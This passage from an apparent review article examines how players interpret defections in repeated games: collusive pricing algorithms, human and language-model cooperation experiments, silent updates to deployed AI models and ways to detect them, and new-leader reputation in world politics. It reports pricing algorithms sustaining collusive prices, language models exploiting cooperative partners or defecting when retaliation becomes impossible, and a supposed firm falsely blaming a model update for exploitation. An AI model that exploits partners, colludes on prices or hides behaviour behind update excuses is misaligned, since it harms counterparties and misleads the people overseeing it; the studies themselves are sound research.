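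Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. Checking which data the algorithm uses wouldn't be enough, because some algorithms described in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* kept prices high without using their rivals' past prices. The paper instead proposes a test based on the idea that an algorithm able to learn a punishment scheme should also be able to learn to exploit one.

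A competing firm has less information than the authorities. Calvano and colleagues point out that if each firm's costs or demand could change without its rival knowing, the rival would have to work out whether a price cut was a deviation or a response to new conditions. They left that case for future research. In their main simulation, costs and demand never change, so exploration is the only innocent reason for a price cut.

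## Experiments with people and with language models

An experimenter can cause a deviation, choose how often it happens and decide what the participants know about it, whereas a firm watching a competitor's prices cannot. Experiments can therefore test whether people and language models make allowances for innocent deviations.

### People who know that moves can go wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. After every round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Participants knew this error rate and knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. At this rate, a partner who always means to cooperate has about a two-in-three chance of defecting by accident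 at least once in eight rounds.

Participants were much slower to punish than people in similar games without errors. The ranges in the table cover versions of the game in which cooperation can be an equilibrium.

| | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Cooperated again right after cooperation broke down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
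| Used strategies that look back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. Most accidents therefore went unpunished, because a partner who meant to cooperate had only a one-in-64 chance of defecting by mistake in two given rounds. Cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones where cooperation could be an equilibrium, but constant defection earned the most where it couldn't. The researchers concluded from a survey and a separate test of generosity that people were lenient mainly because it earned them more. In 2016, a replication project by Camerer and colleagues found a significant effect in the same direction as Fudenberg and colleagues had.

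People tolerated rare errors better than frequent ones. In the version with the largest gains from cooperation, they cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. If people had kept choosing cooperation 78% of the time, the reversals at the highest rate would have lowered the observed figure only to 71%, so the rest of the drop came from people choosing to cooperate less often.

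These reversals, like the errors in Mahadew and Shock's simulations, resemble exploration but not learning. The participants were still learning how to play, but each pair met for only one short game, so nobody could watch a partner's policy develop.

### Judging whether a system has changed

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how people detect change when there is no partner. Participants saw a series of balls drawn from an urn with more red balls than blue. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn with more blue than red. Participants knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, so Massey and Wu could compare their answers with the correct ones under Bayes' rule.

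The correct answer depends heavily on the setting. The table shows the probability that the switch has already happened if the first few balls are all blue.

| Blue balls in a row | Urns 60% one colour, 2% chance of a switch per draw | Urns 90% one colour, 10% chance of a switch per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 92% |
| 3 | 13% | 99% |

Massey and Wu found that people adjust too little to such differences. They respond mainly to the balls they see and too little to the system that produces them, a bias the paper calls system neglect. Someone who gave similar answers in both settings would overreact in the first and underreact in the second. The pattern appeared in two experiments on judging probabilities and one on predicting the next ball. The pattern is relative, so people could overreact in every setting and still fit it, as long as they overreacted most when change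 was rare and the signals were noisy.

A long-standing partner who explores often resembles the first setting, because real changes are rare and a single defection is weak evidence of one. If people judge partners as they judge urns, they will tend to overreact to that partner's exploration. They will also be slow to accept a clear change in a partner known to be unpredictable. Massey and Wu compare system neglect to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character rather than their situation. But urns have no motives and don't respond to the observer, so applying the urn results to partners is a guess. Fudenberg and colleagues' participants did take the error rate into account by being lenient, but they may not have adjusted enough.

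Practice does not reliably fix the problem. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) tested people in 12 such settings. Average performance improved with experience, but the improvement was significant in some settings and almost absent in others. It depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was.

### People who play against algorithms

Duersch and colleagues (2010) studied people playing against computers that followed simple learning rules modelled on human behaviour. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* contrasts that work with its own experiment, in which people competed with Q-learners that had already taught themselves to set prices and were no longer learning. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheapest firm as long as its price was no higher than 4, and the competitive price was 1.

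In markets with two firms, prices were about the same whether a person faced another person or an algorithm, and higher when both firms were algorithms. In markets with three firms, a single algorithm made prices more competitive than in all-human markets. When most firms used algorithms, prices could exceed those in all-human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. Results in mixed markets varied widely because people responded to the algorithms differently.

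The same article describes an experiment by Normann and Sternberg, who varied whether participants knew that a competitor was a computer. Knowing made no difference. The computer played tit-for-tat, so the result doesn't show how people would react if they knew that a competitor was learning.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people played in the same kind of two-firm market. A third of them set their own prices. Another third could hand all decisions in a game to a frozen Q-learner, and the rest could take its advice and override it. The algorithm had learned win-stay lose-shift:

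| Algorithm's last price | Competitor's last price | Algorithm's next price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the competitor is a person who tries a price of 3. They win every customer and earn 180 instead of 120, and the algorithm then charges 1. If the person also charges 1, each firm earns 30 and the algorithm goes back to 4. Undercutting every second round therefore earns an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from steady cooperation.

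But a person who wants to cooperate again might go straight back to 4. They would sell nothing, and the algorithm would keep charging 1 until the person matched it. People are unlikely to guess this, because they rarely use win-stay lose-shift themselves. Normann and colleagues point out that a grim trigger would be worse, since it would treat a competitor's exploration or mistakes as deviations and never return to high prices.

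Depending on the treatment and the game, between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm. More used it when they could override it, but use declined with experience either way. Normann and colleagues attribute this decline to participants who overrode or undercut the algorithm's prices, which discouraged others from using it. By the last of the five games, prices were highest among people who had no algorithm, although two copies of the algorithm would have kept prices at 4.

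### GPT-4 and a single defection

In the best-known experiment on language models, reported in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After the first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the units of payment made no difference. GPT-4 was released in 2023 and has long since been replaced.

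This looks like a permanent grudge, but defecting also earned GPT-4 more in every remaining round, because the program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start. The test therefore can't show whether a model has misjudged its partner or has correctly recognized that it can exploit that partner.

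In another version of the test, the prompt mentioned that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, and GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round 3. The program made the same moves and defection was still more profitable, so mentioning mistakes was enough to change GPT-4's behaviour. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found similar harshness in a GPT model instructed to value fairness. After a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected, the model cooperated again only about 2% of the time.

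### What newer models do

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and measured how often each cooperated after its co-player cooperated or defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
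| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso classes the Claude models as reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders" that behave like a grim trigger. The last column doesn't support that distinction, because a strict tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection and would score 0% there without holding any grudge. A permanent grudge would lower the figure in the middle column, because the model would keep defecting after its partner had gone back to cooperating. The Claude models score high enough there that they can have held few grudges. The Gemini models score lower and may have held more, but the end of the game explains part of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round 9 but never in round 10, the announced last round. Its partner would see this strategic switch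 when it could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10.

The figures also combine results from all of a model's co-players, including programs that always defect, which no model should forgive. The larger models played each program only once per game. The reported totals are also inconsistent, since one part of the study is listed as having 54,560 trials, more than the 51,906 listed for the whole study.

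Other 2026 studies also found that cooperation drops sharply after a defection. *CoopEval* (2026) reports defection rates of 80% to 100% against co-players that defected in the previous round. Giving models more detailed information about a co-player's past slightly reduced cooperation, though the wording of that information may have been the cause. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, reacted strongly to betrayal. They mostly ended up in mutual defection with an extortioner and in mutual cooperation with a generous partner. In their written reasoning, they often worked out the best move for a single round, which led them to defect when cooperation would have earned more in the long run. Models trained only to follow instructions adapted much less to either partner.

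A longer record should help an agent put one defection in proportion, but it also preserves old offences. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall weakens models' intention to cooperate. But one of its models, Llama-4-Scout-17B, kept cooperating in a related game with both short and long memory. With the short memory it reasoned about the risk of immediate punishment, and with the long one it described a stable pattern of cooperation and mentioned tit-for-tat.

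### Random errors and an injected betrayal

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing each move. They turned the strategies into programs that played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, they reversed 10% of moves at random. The table gives the average points per round in matches between two strategies written to be cooperative. The last column appears to come from the matches with reversed moves.

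| Model and prompt | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told the game's rules | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, given a story first | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told the game's rules | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a story first | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 with this much noise, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. Claude's standard cooperative strategies therefore did worse than tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues observed that these strategies often compared the two players' running totals, which random errors can make unequal, and this may have contributed to the low scores. When Claude first planned for a situation such as a trade negotiation and then turned the plan into a strategy for the game, noise lowered the scores much less. The strategies couldn't change once written, so these matches test how well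 a model plans for errors rather than how it interprets them during play.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested how an agent responds during play when its partner betrays it. Two agents built on Gemini Pro chose how much to produce, and each earned 15 minus their combined output on every unit it produced. If both act selfishly, they produce 5 each and earn 25 each, but if they produce 3.75 each, they earn about 28 each. In round 6, the experimenters raised one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable way to betray a partner producing 3.75. The other agent responded by producing 5. In round 7, the experimenters cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

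Yao and colleagues interpret this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. The most profitable reply to 5.625 is about 4.7, so they regard the agent's higher output of 5 as punishment. But the agent would also produce 5 if it had stopped cooperating. The forgiveness came after a large concession, whereas a partner that had only been exploring would just return to 3.75, and the test doesn't show whether that would have been enough. The published example is a single run. In a companion game, the researchers' sample prompt told agents to punish exploitation, so some of the retaliation may have come from instructions.

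### How much depends on the prompt

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much small changes in presentation affect cooperation. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points.

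| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the same persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of the memory | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with its persona in a plain format and in 23% with the same persona in a descriptive format. The format of the memory had a much smaller effect, and only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant.

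For three of the four models, the persona had a larger effect when two copies played each other than when the model played fixed programs. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Each copy reacts to the other's changed moves, much as two players do in a feud.

Ye and colleagues measured overall cooperation, not the response to a single defection, so their results don't show how much forgiveness depends on the prompt. The results do make it unsafe to judge a model's character from one test. The four-point gap Affonso found between Claude and Gemini after a defection is tiny compared with the effect of reformatting a persona. The sharp fall in cooperation after a defection is better established, because several research teams have found it with several models and prompts.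 It is much less certain whether a model resumes cooperation when its partner does.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these experiments varies whether a co-player is exploring, learning or has switched strategy while keeping its visible moves the same. Akata and colleagues came closest with their sentence about mistakes. Tools for interpreting models' play also tend to leave out learners. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, infer a model's "behavioural intention" by matching its moves to four fixed strategies, so they have no separate category for a model that changes its policy during a game.

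The missing experiment could build on the twelve-move example from earlier. The example's first eight moves, with defections in rounds 5 and 8, could easily come from any of the three kinds of player.

1. Program an explorer, a learner and a switcher as in that example, but make all of them likely to answer defection with defection. Retaliating against an innocent player then costs points, as it didn't in GPT-4's test.
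2. Simulate each program with a partner that always cooperates until it happens to produce those eight moves. This should take between about 200 and 550 games for each program.
3. Show every participant the same eight rounds and let them take over the cooperating partner's place. Tell one group that the co-player explores, another that it learns and a third that it may switch for advantage. Tell a fourth group only that all three are equally likely.
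4. Ask how likely the co-player is to cooperate in the next round and twenty rounds later. Then let the participants play on against the real program, with no announced last round.

The experimenters wouldn't have to deceive anyone, because each program really produced the record. In round 9 the groups would differ only in what they knew about the cause. If the first three groups all responded the same way, they would be neglecting the system, as Massey and Wu's participants did. The fourth group should give the explorer a probability of 17%, the learner 48% and the switcher 35%. If its members instead behaved like the people warned of a switch, they would be treating an ambiguous change as betrayal by default. The later rounds would show how long that belief lasted once an innocent co-player went back to cooperating.

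Language models could take the same test, with several wordings of each explanation and several persona formats to separate the effects of phrasing from those of the cause. The experimenters could also track how a model's predictions about its opponent change as it reasons. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a small reasoning model through thirty-round games and estimates, after each sentence of its reasoning, the probability it assigns to its opponent always cooperating. The opponents in that study never change, but the same measurement with a learner among the possible opponents could show whether a model that retaliates has misidentified the cause or has identified it correctly and retaliated anyway.

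## Updates to deployed AI models as unannounced changes of behaviour

A business that uses a language model to negotiate or trade usually doesn't run the model itself. Its software sends each request to a provider with an identifier for the model. The provider can change what runs under that identifier between rounds. The agent's partner then faces a different policy, even though the agent has learned nothing from the game and its owner may not have chosen the change.

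### What can change behind the same name

The most obvious change is to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A provider may fine-tune them (train the model further on selected examples) or store them less precisely to save money. Without changing the weights, the provider can also rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), adjust a classifier that blocks unsafe requests, or change the routing that decides which model or server handles a request.

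Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. Also in 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

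An identifier can be a snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, deepseek-chat, which DeepSeek has kept in service since May 2024. The model behind it went through ten releases in nineteen months. The paper defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the provider doesn't disclose. DeepSeek listed the ten releases in its release notes, so they weren't silent in this sense, but a partner that saw only the alias would have had no warning.

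### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored how well nine companies that serve their own models disclose changes. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 (44.4%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Documents identifiers that fix an exact version | 5 |
| Describes behaviour changes in existing versions | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
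| Publishes a central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match a response to the version it tested | 0 |

They also scored seven hosts, companies that serve models built by others, on a separate scale with four criteria. Six of the hosts met three criteria, but only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it stored a model's weights.

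One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The zero in the last row is more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The scores measure disclosure rather than change, so a company with a low score may rarely alter its models.

### How much behaviour changes

In the best-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two openly different versions, so it shows how large an update's effect can be, although people often cite it as evidence of silent updates. Some variation also occurs without any update. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition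 Drift in Language Models* (2026), the same study found that a single version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

Newer studies have found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-5's behaviour through the same interface in August and October 2025. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. A different team ran the August test, so differences in procedure may explain part of the reversal.

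*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a complete change in a dated snapshot, which should be more stable. When GPT-4o evaluated agents that adapt themselves, the effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the snapshot were the same and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. But they had no confirmation of one, and a fault in the test software could also produce an exact zero every time.

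The most careful comparison found a smaller change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The same GPT-4.1 snapshot answered 5,400 requests in September 2025 and another 5,400 a year later. Both times it gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A joint test of nine such effects found that the results differed between the two years (p = 0.005), though no single effect differed significantly under the strictest test. Five weeks after the second run, the gap was 0.38.

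Replacing a model can change how it favours a group as well as how much. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the extra amount for elite ones fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who had studied the old model would have correctly predicted that the new one favoured elite founders, but not that the gap in funding rates would grow while the gap in amounts shrank.

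None of these tests measured cooperation, but Affonso's results from the previous section give a rough idea of how an update could change it. After a co-player cooperated, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 15 percentage points less often than Gemini 3 Pro. If a provider switched an alias from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a CUSUM detector with the earlier threshold of 6.9 would need about 125 rounds to detect the change.

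### Detecting a new model from tied answers

It's possible to test for an update without waiting for the model's behaviour in the game to reveal it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the choice favours the highest score. If two tokens with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ are far ahead of the rest, the probability of the first is

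$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

When two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. If an update raises $z_1$ by 0.05, $p_1$ rises from 50% to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. A change too small to notice in ordinary conversation can therefore replace two alternating answers with one at a low temperature.

Chauvin and colleagues use this in a method called B3IT, which needs only the model's replies:

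1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep five that produce different first tokens.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. Send each prompt three more times every day and compare the replies with the record.
4. Report a change if the replies differ from the record for at least four days.

If the model hasn't changed and each prompt has two equally likely replies, all three replies to a given prompt will match each other a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts on the same day only about once in 1,000 days.

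In laboratory tests, the researchers altered small models slightly and measured how well B3IT separated them from the originals. It scored 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The next-best method that uses only replies scored 0.61 at the same cost. They then monitored 53 endpoints (each a model served by a particular company) for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

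An earlier method from the same group compares the probabilities that some providers return with each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used it to monitor 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosts declined to give details and two other companies didn't reply.

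A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with no recognisable pattern, but it needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

An agent in a repeated game faces a harder problem, because it seldom has direct access to its partner's model. Even if it can test the public endpoint its partner uses, the test won't reveal new instructions from the partner's owner. A detected change also doesn't mean that the partner will cooperate less.

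### An update in the middle of a relationship

An update can look exactly like a strategic switch, since it comes suddenly and lasts. But the provider usually makes it for reasons unrelated to the game, such as cost or safety, so it needn't come when the agent would gain most from defecting. A change of government is also abrupt, but other states know when it happens. Some updates instead produce scattered odd moves that resemble exploration, as when a routing fault sends 16% of requests to the wrong server.

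The best clue may come from the agent's other partners. Suppose an agent deals with five partners that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of switching strategy in any week. The chance that three or more independently switch in the same week is about 1 in 100,000. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, the model's endpoint has about a 1 in 60 chance of changing each week. If several partners changed together, an update would be a much better explanation than independent switches, unless something else had affected them all, such as a sudden rise in costs.

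An agent that suspects its partner has been updated should treat it as a new player and relearn its policy. Waiting for the old behaviour to return won't help, and retaliation can work only through the partner's owner. The two may stop cooperating even if the new model is as cooperative as the old one, as happened when researchers gave pricing algorithms new partners from separate training runs.

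Facchini and both Chauvin teams tested models without a partner that had come to rely on them, so their results don't show whether such a partner would treat an update as a breach.

### Notices, fixed versions and retesting

Advance notice would let partners prepare for a change. Facchini compared the minimum notice that companies promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave for models in the study:

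| Company | Stated minimum | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not yet retired (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. These notice periods apply to retirement, not to smaller changes to a model still in service, and no contract that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. Notice also has to reach the partner. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026, it announced the change in its changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate it.

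Pinning, which means using a fixed snapshot, prevents the provider from swapping the model through an alias, but the systems around the weights can still change. Anthropic says it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", but Facchini notes that this promise excludes routing, safety filters and default settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that behaviour under a pinned Claude identifier changed between June and August 2026, and that two questions on veterinary topics began to be refused. A new safety filter could have caused those refusals without breaking Anthropic's promise.

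Owners can also retest an updated model before it deals with partners again. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that owners write down how the model must behave, test each kind of risk separately and block any update that fails. In a manual trial of 25 programming prompts on several Claude models, code from Claude Sonnet 4 in one case passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change, but the model's answers also varied between runs on the same prompt, so the failure may have been chance.

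For a repeated game, the owner could simulate 100 rounds with a cooperative partner and reject the update if the model defects more than 11 times, as in the earlier example of Radner's reviews. A model that still cooperates 95% of the time would rarely fail, but one that had fallen to 85% would fail about five times in six. The real partner would lose nothing during the test. But the owner can block an update only if the old version is still available, and testing after a silent update can only show what damage it has done.

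### When an update becomes an excuse

If partners forgive bad behaviour caused by updates, some owners will falsely blame updates. A firm could tell its agent to exploit a partner and then claim that the provider had changed the model. The partner couldn't check this, because no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample lets outsiders match a response to a tested version. For the same reason, an honest firm would have trouble proving its innocence. Outsiders may not be free to investigate either, since six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so.

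Better records would make false claims harder. Facchini recommends that every response identify the version that produced it. Replicate, one of the hosts, already gives each deployment an identifier calculated from its contents, so anyone who recorded the identifier can later check whether the deployment has changed. The record would also need to cover the owner's instructions, or a firm could change them and still truthfully say that the model is the same.

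Partners can also limit how much an owner gains by blaming an update. A partner that blames an update every month is claiming that changes happen about 14 times as often as Chauvin and colleagues measured, although their detector probably missed small changes. Compensation works even if nobody can establish the cause. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 points, and the partner loses 3. If the agent's owner has to give back those 3 points whenever it blames an update, it ends up 1 point worse off for each defection it falsely excuses. An honest owner would have to compensate its partner too, which gives it a reason to test updates first.

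## New leaders and how rival states reassess them

When a state changes its leader, rival states know when the change happened, whereas the partner of an updated AI model may get no warning. But the rivals don't know what will follow, and they still have to decide how much of what they learned about the old leader applies to the new one.

In 1956 the Soviet leadership began a campaign to discredit Stalin, who had died three years earlier. American officials had to judge whether it marked a real change of policy or only an attempt to look different. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, quote a record from that year in which officials wondered whether the new leaders hoped to gain respectability abroad through "a complete break with the past".

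### The turnover trap

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford, 2007) models how states bargain in a crisis when their leaders may soon lose office. In the model, successive leaders of the same state can differ in resolve, their willingness to fight rather than give way. Each leader knows their own resolve, but a rival can only infer it from the leader's behaviour. A leader's chance of losing office depends on how they bargain and how conflicts turn out.

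In *What's Up with the Heated Foreign Policy on the Korean Peninsula?*, Moore explains why a new leader and an established rival both take risks early on, although neither wants a war. The new leader wants to look tough, because a reputation for giving way would invite demands for years. The rival wants to know whether the new leader is tough, and can find out by provoking them. Threats and military exercises are informative because they raise the risk of war, which a leader who really wants to avoid a fight would not accept for long.

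A simpler model in the appendix to Renshon and colleagues' paper shows how often this can go wrong. In the model, a rival decides whether to challenge a new leader, who then resists or backs down.

| Outcome | Rival's payoff | New leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 2 |
| Challenge, leader backs down | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge, leader resists | −1 | −1 |

These are the payoffs of an ordinary leader, who would rather back down than fight. A minority of leaders are tough and always resist. The same crisis arises twice, and the rival considers only the current one.

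Suppose 20% of new leaders are tough. In equilibrium, an ordinary leader resists the first challenge with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The rival therefore meets resistance 40% of the time, and half of the leaders who resist are bluffing. The rival challenges anyway, because it has a 60% chance of gaining a point and a 40% chance of losing one. In the second crisis, ordinary leaders have no reputation left to protect, so they back down. If the leader values both crises equally, a rival that met resistance the first time challenges again only half the time. The chance of a fight falls from 40% in the first crisis to 10% in the second.

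Part of this fall occurs only because the model ends after two crises. The model also leaves out the rival's wish to learn about the leader for future crises, which would give the rival another reason to challenge. In the model, ordinary leaders never bluff if they give the second crisis less than half the weight of the first, perhaps because they expect to be out of office by then. They also have no reason to bluff if the rival is certain that they aren't tough.

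Moore applied Wolford's argument to tension between North and South Korea when Kim Jong-un and Park Geun-hye were both fairly new in office. Each had a reputation to build and an unfamiliar opponent to test. Wolford expected the tension to ease once each side had learned enough about the other. A reader of Moore's article objected that some new leaders try reassurance instead. Kim Dae-jung began his "sunshine" policy towards the North when he took office in 1998. Some of Gorbachev's early moves were tough and others conciliatory, and the conciliatory ones turned out to be a better guide to his policy.

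### Which new leaders face the most danger

Wu, Licht and Wolford argue in *Same as the Old Boss?* (2021) that the trap arises only when there is both uncertainty about a new leader's resolve and an expectation that the leader will be around for future disputes. Whether a change of leader produces both depends on the political system and on whether the new leader inherits the predecessor's supporters. The table summarises Licht's reasoning in Binghamton University's *Turnover test*.

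| | Newcomer has the predecessor's supporters | Newcomer has different supporters |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | Lower risk: rivals expect similar policies | Higher risk: the leader is secure for a term, but rivals don't know what to expect |
| **Autocracy** | Higher risk: the leader is secure and free to choose a new policy | Lower risk: the leader may not last and is busy with enemies at home |

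The paper's example of an autocratic heir is Bashar al-Assad, who took over Syria from his father in 2000. Binghamton University adds the example of the threats Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un exchanged in 2017. Trump had replaced a president from the other party, and Kim, like Assad, had inherited power.

In data on rival states from 1918 to 2007, Wu, Licht and Wolford found that disputes became less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office, but only for the two higher-risk types. Their abstract gives no figure for the size of this effect. Ratner, in *The Leftovers*, reports that changes of leader were somewhat less dangerous overall in democracies than in autocracies.

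The decline fits the idea that rivals gradually learn about each other. It could also arise if leaders who get into serious disputes tend to lose office, which would leave calmer leaders among those with long tenures. But that account would have to explain why the decline appears in only two of the four groups.

A competing explanation is that rivals respond to the policy shift they expect. If a new leader seems more hawkish than the predecessor, a rival may seek an early confrontation to show resolve or to secure gains before the new leader gains experience. If the new leader seems more dovish, the rival holds back in the hope of better relations. Statistical evidence from rivalries since the Second World War supports this explanation. Among elected leaders, only those to the right of their predecessors tended to face a risk of military challenge that started high and later declined.

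The two explanations make opposite predictions in some cases. When a left-wing party defeats a right-wing government, the turnover trap predicts danger and the hawkishness argument predicts calm. When a governing party replaces its leader with a hardliner, the predictions are reversed. The existing tests don't show which explanation is right, because one measures whether disputes escalate and the other measures whether a state becomes a target. A leader's place on the left-right scale also only roughly indicates their willingness to fight.

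The difference affects what counts as a misreading. In the turnover trap, a rival provokes the newcomer because it doesn't know what to expect. In the other account, the rival challenges the newcomer because it predicts a hawk. If the newcomer had meant to continue the old policy, the challenge may create the hostility it was meant to prevent.

*Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which uses evidence from ancient China, proposes that successors begin under domestic constraints, whatever their absolute strength. If so, a new ruler's first moves may reflect temporary weakness at home, and a rival that took them for settled policy would misjudge the ruler's later moves.

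A change of leader can also affect behaviour before it happens, since other states often expect it. Wolford (2012) found that the expected successor's resolve affects both the terms states agree on now and whether they fight, because successors can renegotiate what they inherit. According to *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace*, a state paying heavily to deter an adversary may prefer to wait if that adversary is likely to change its leader, because the expense might not last much longer.

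### When partners carry on as before

Uncertainty about a new leader should also make partners more cautious. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) expected a state's arms suppliers to send it fewer weapons after a change of leader, because they would be less sure how the new leader would use them. He expected the largest drop when the new leader had different supporters from the previous one or held a great deal of personal power.

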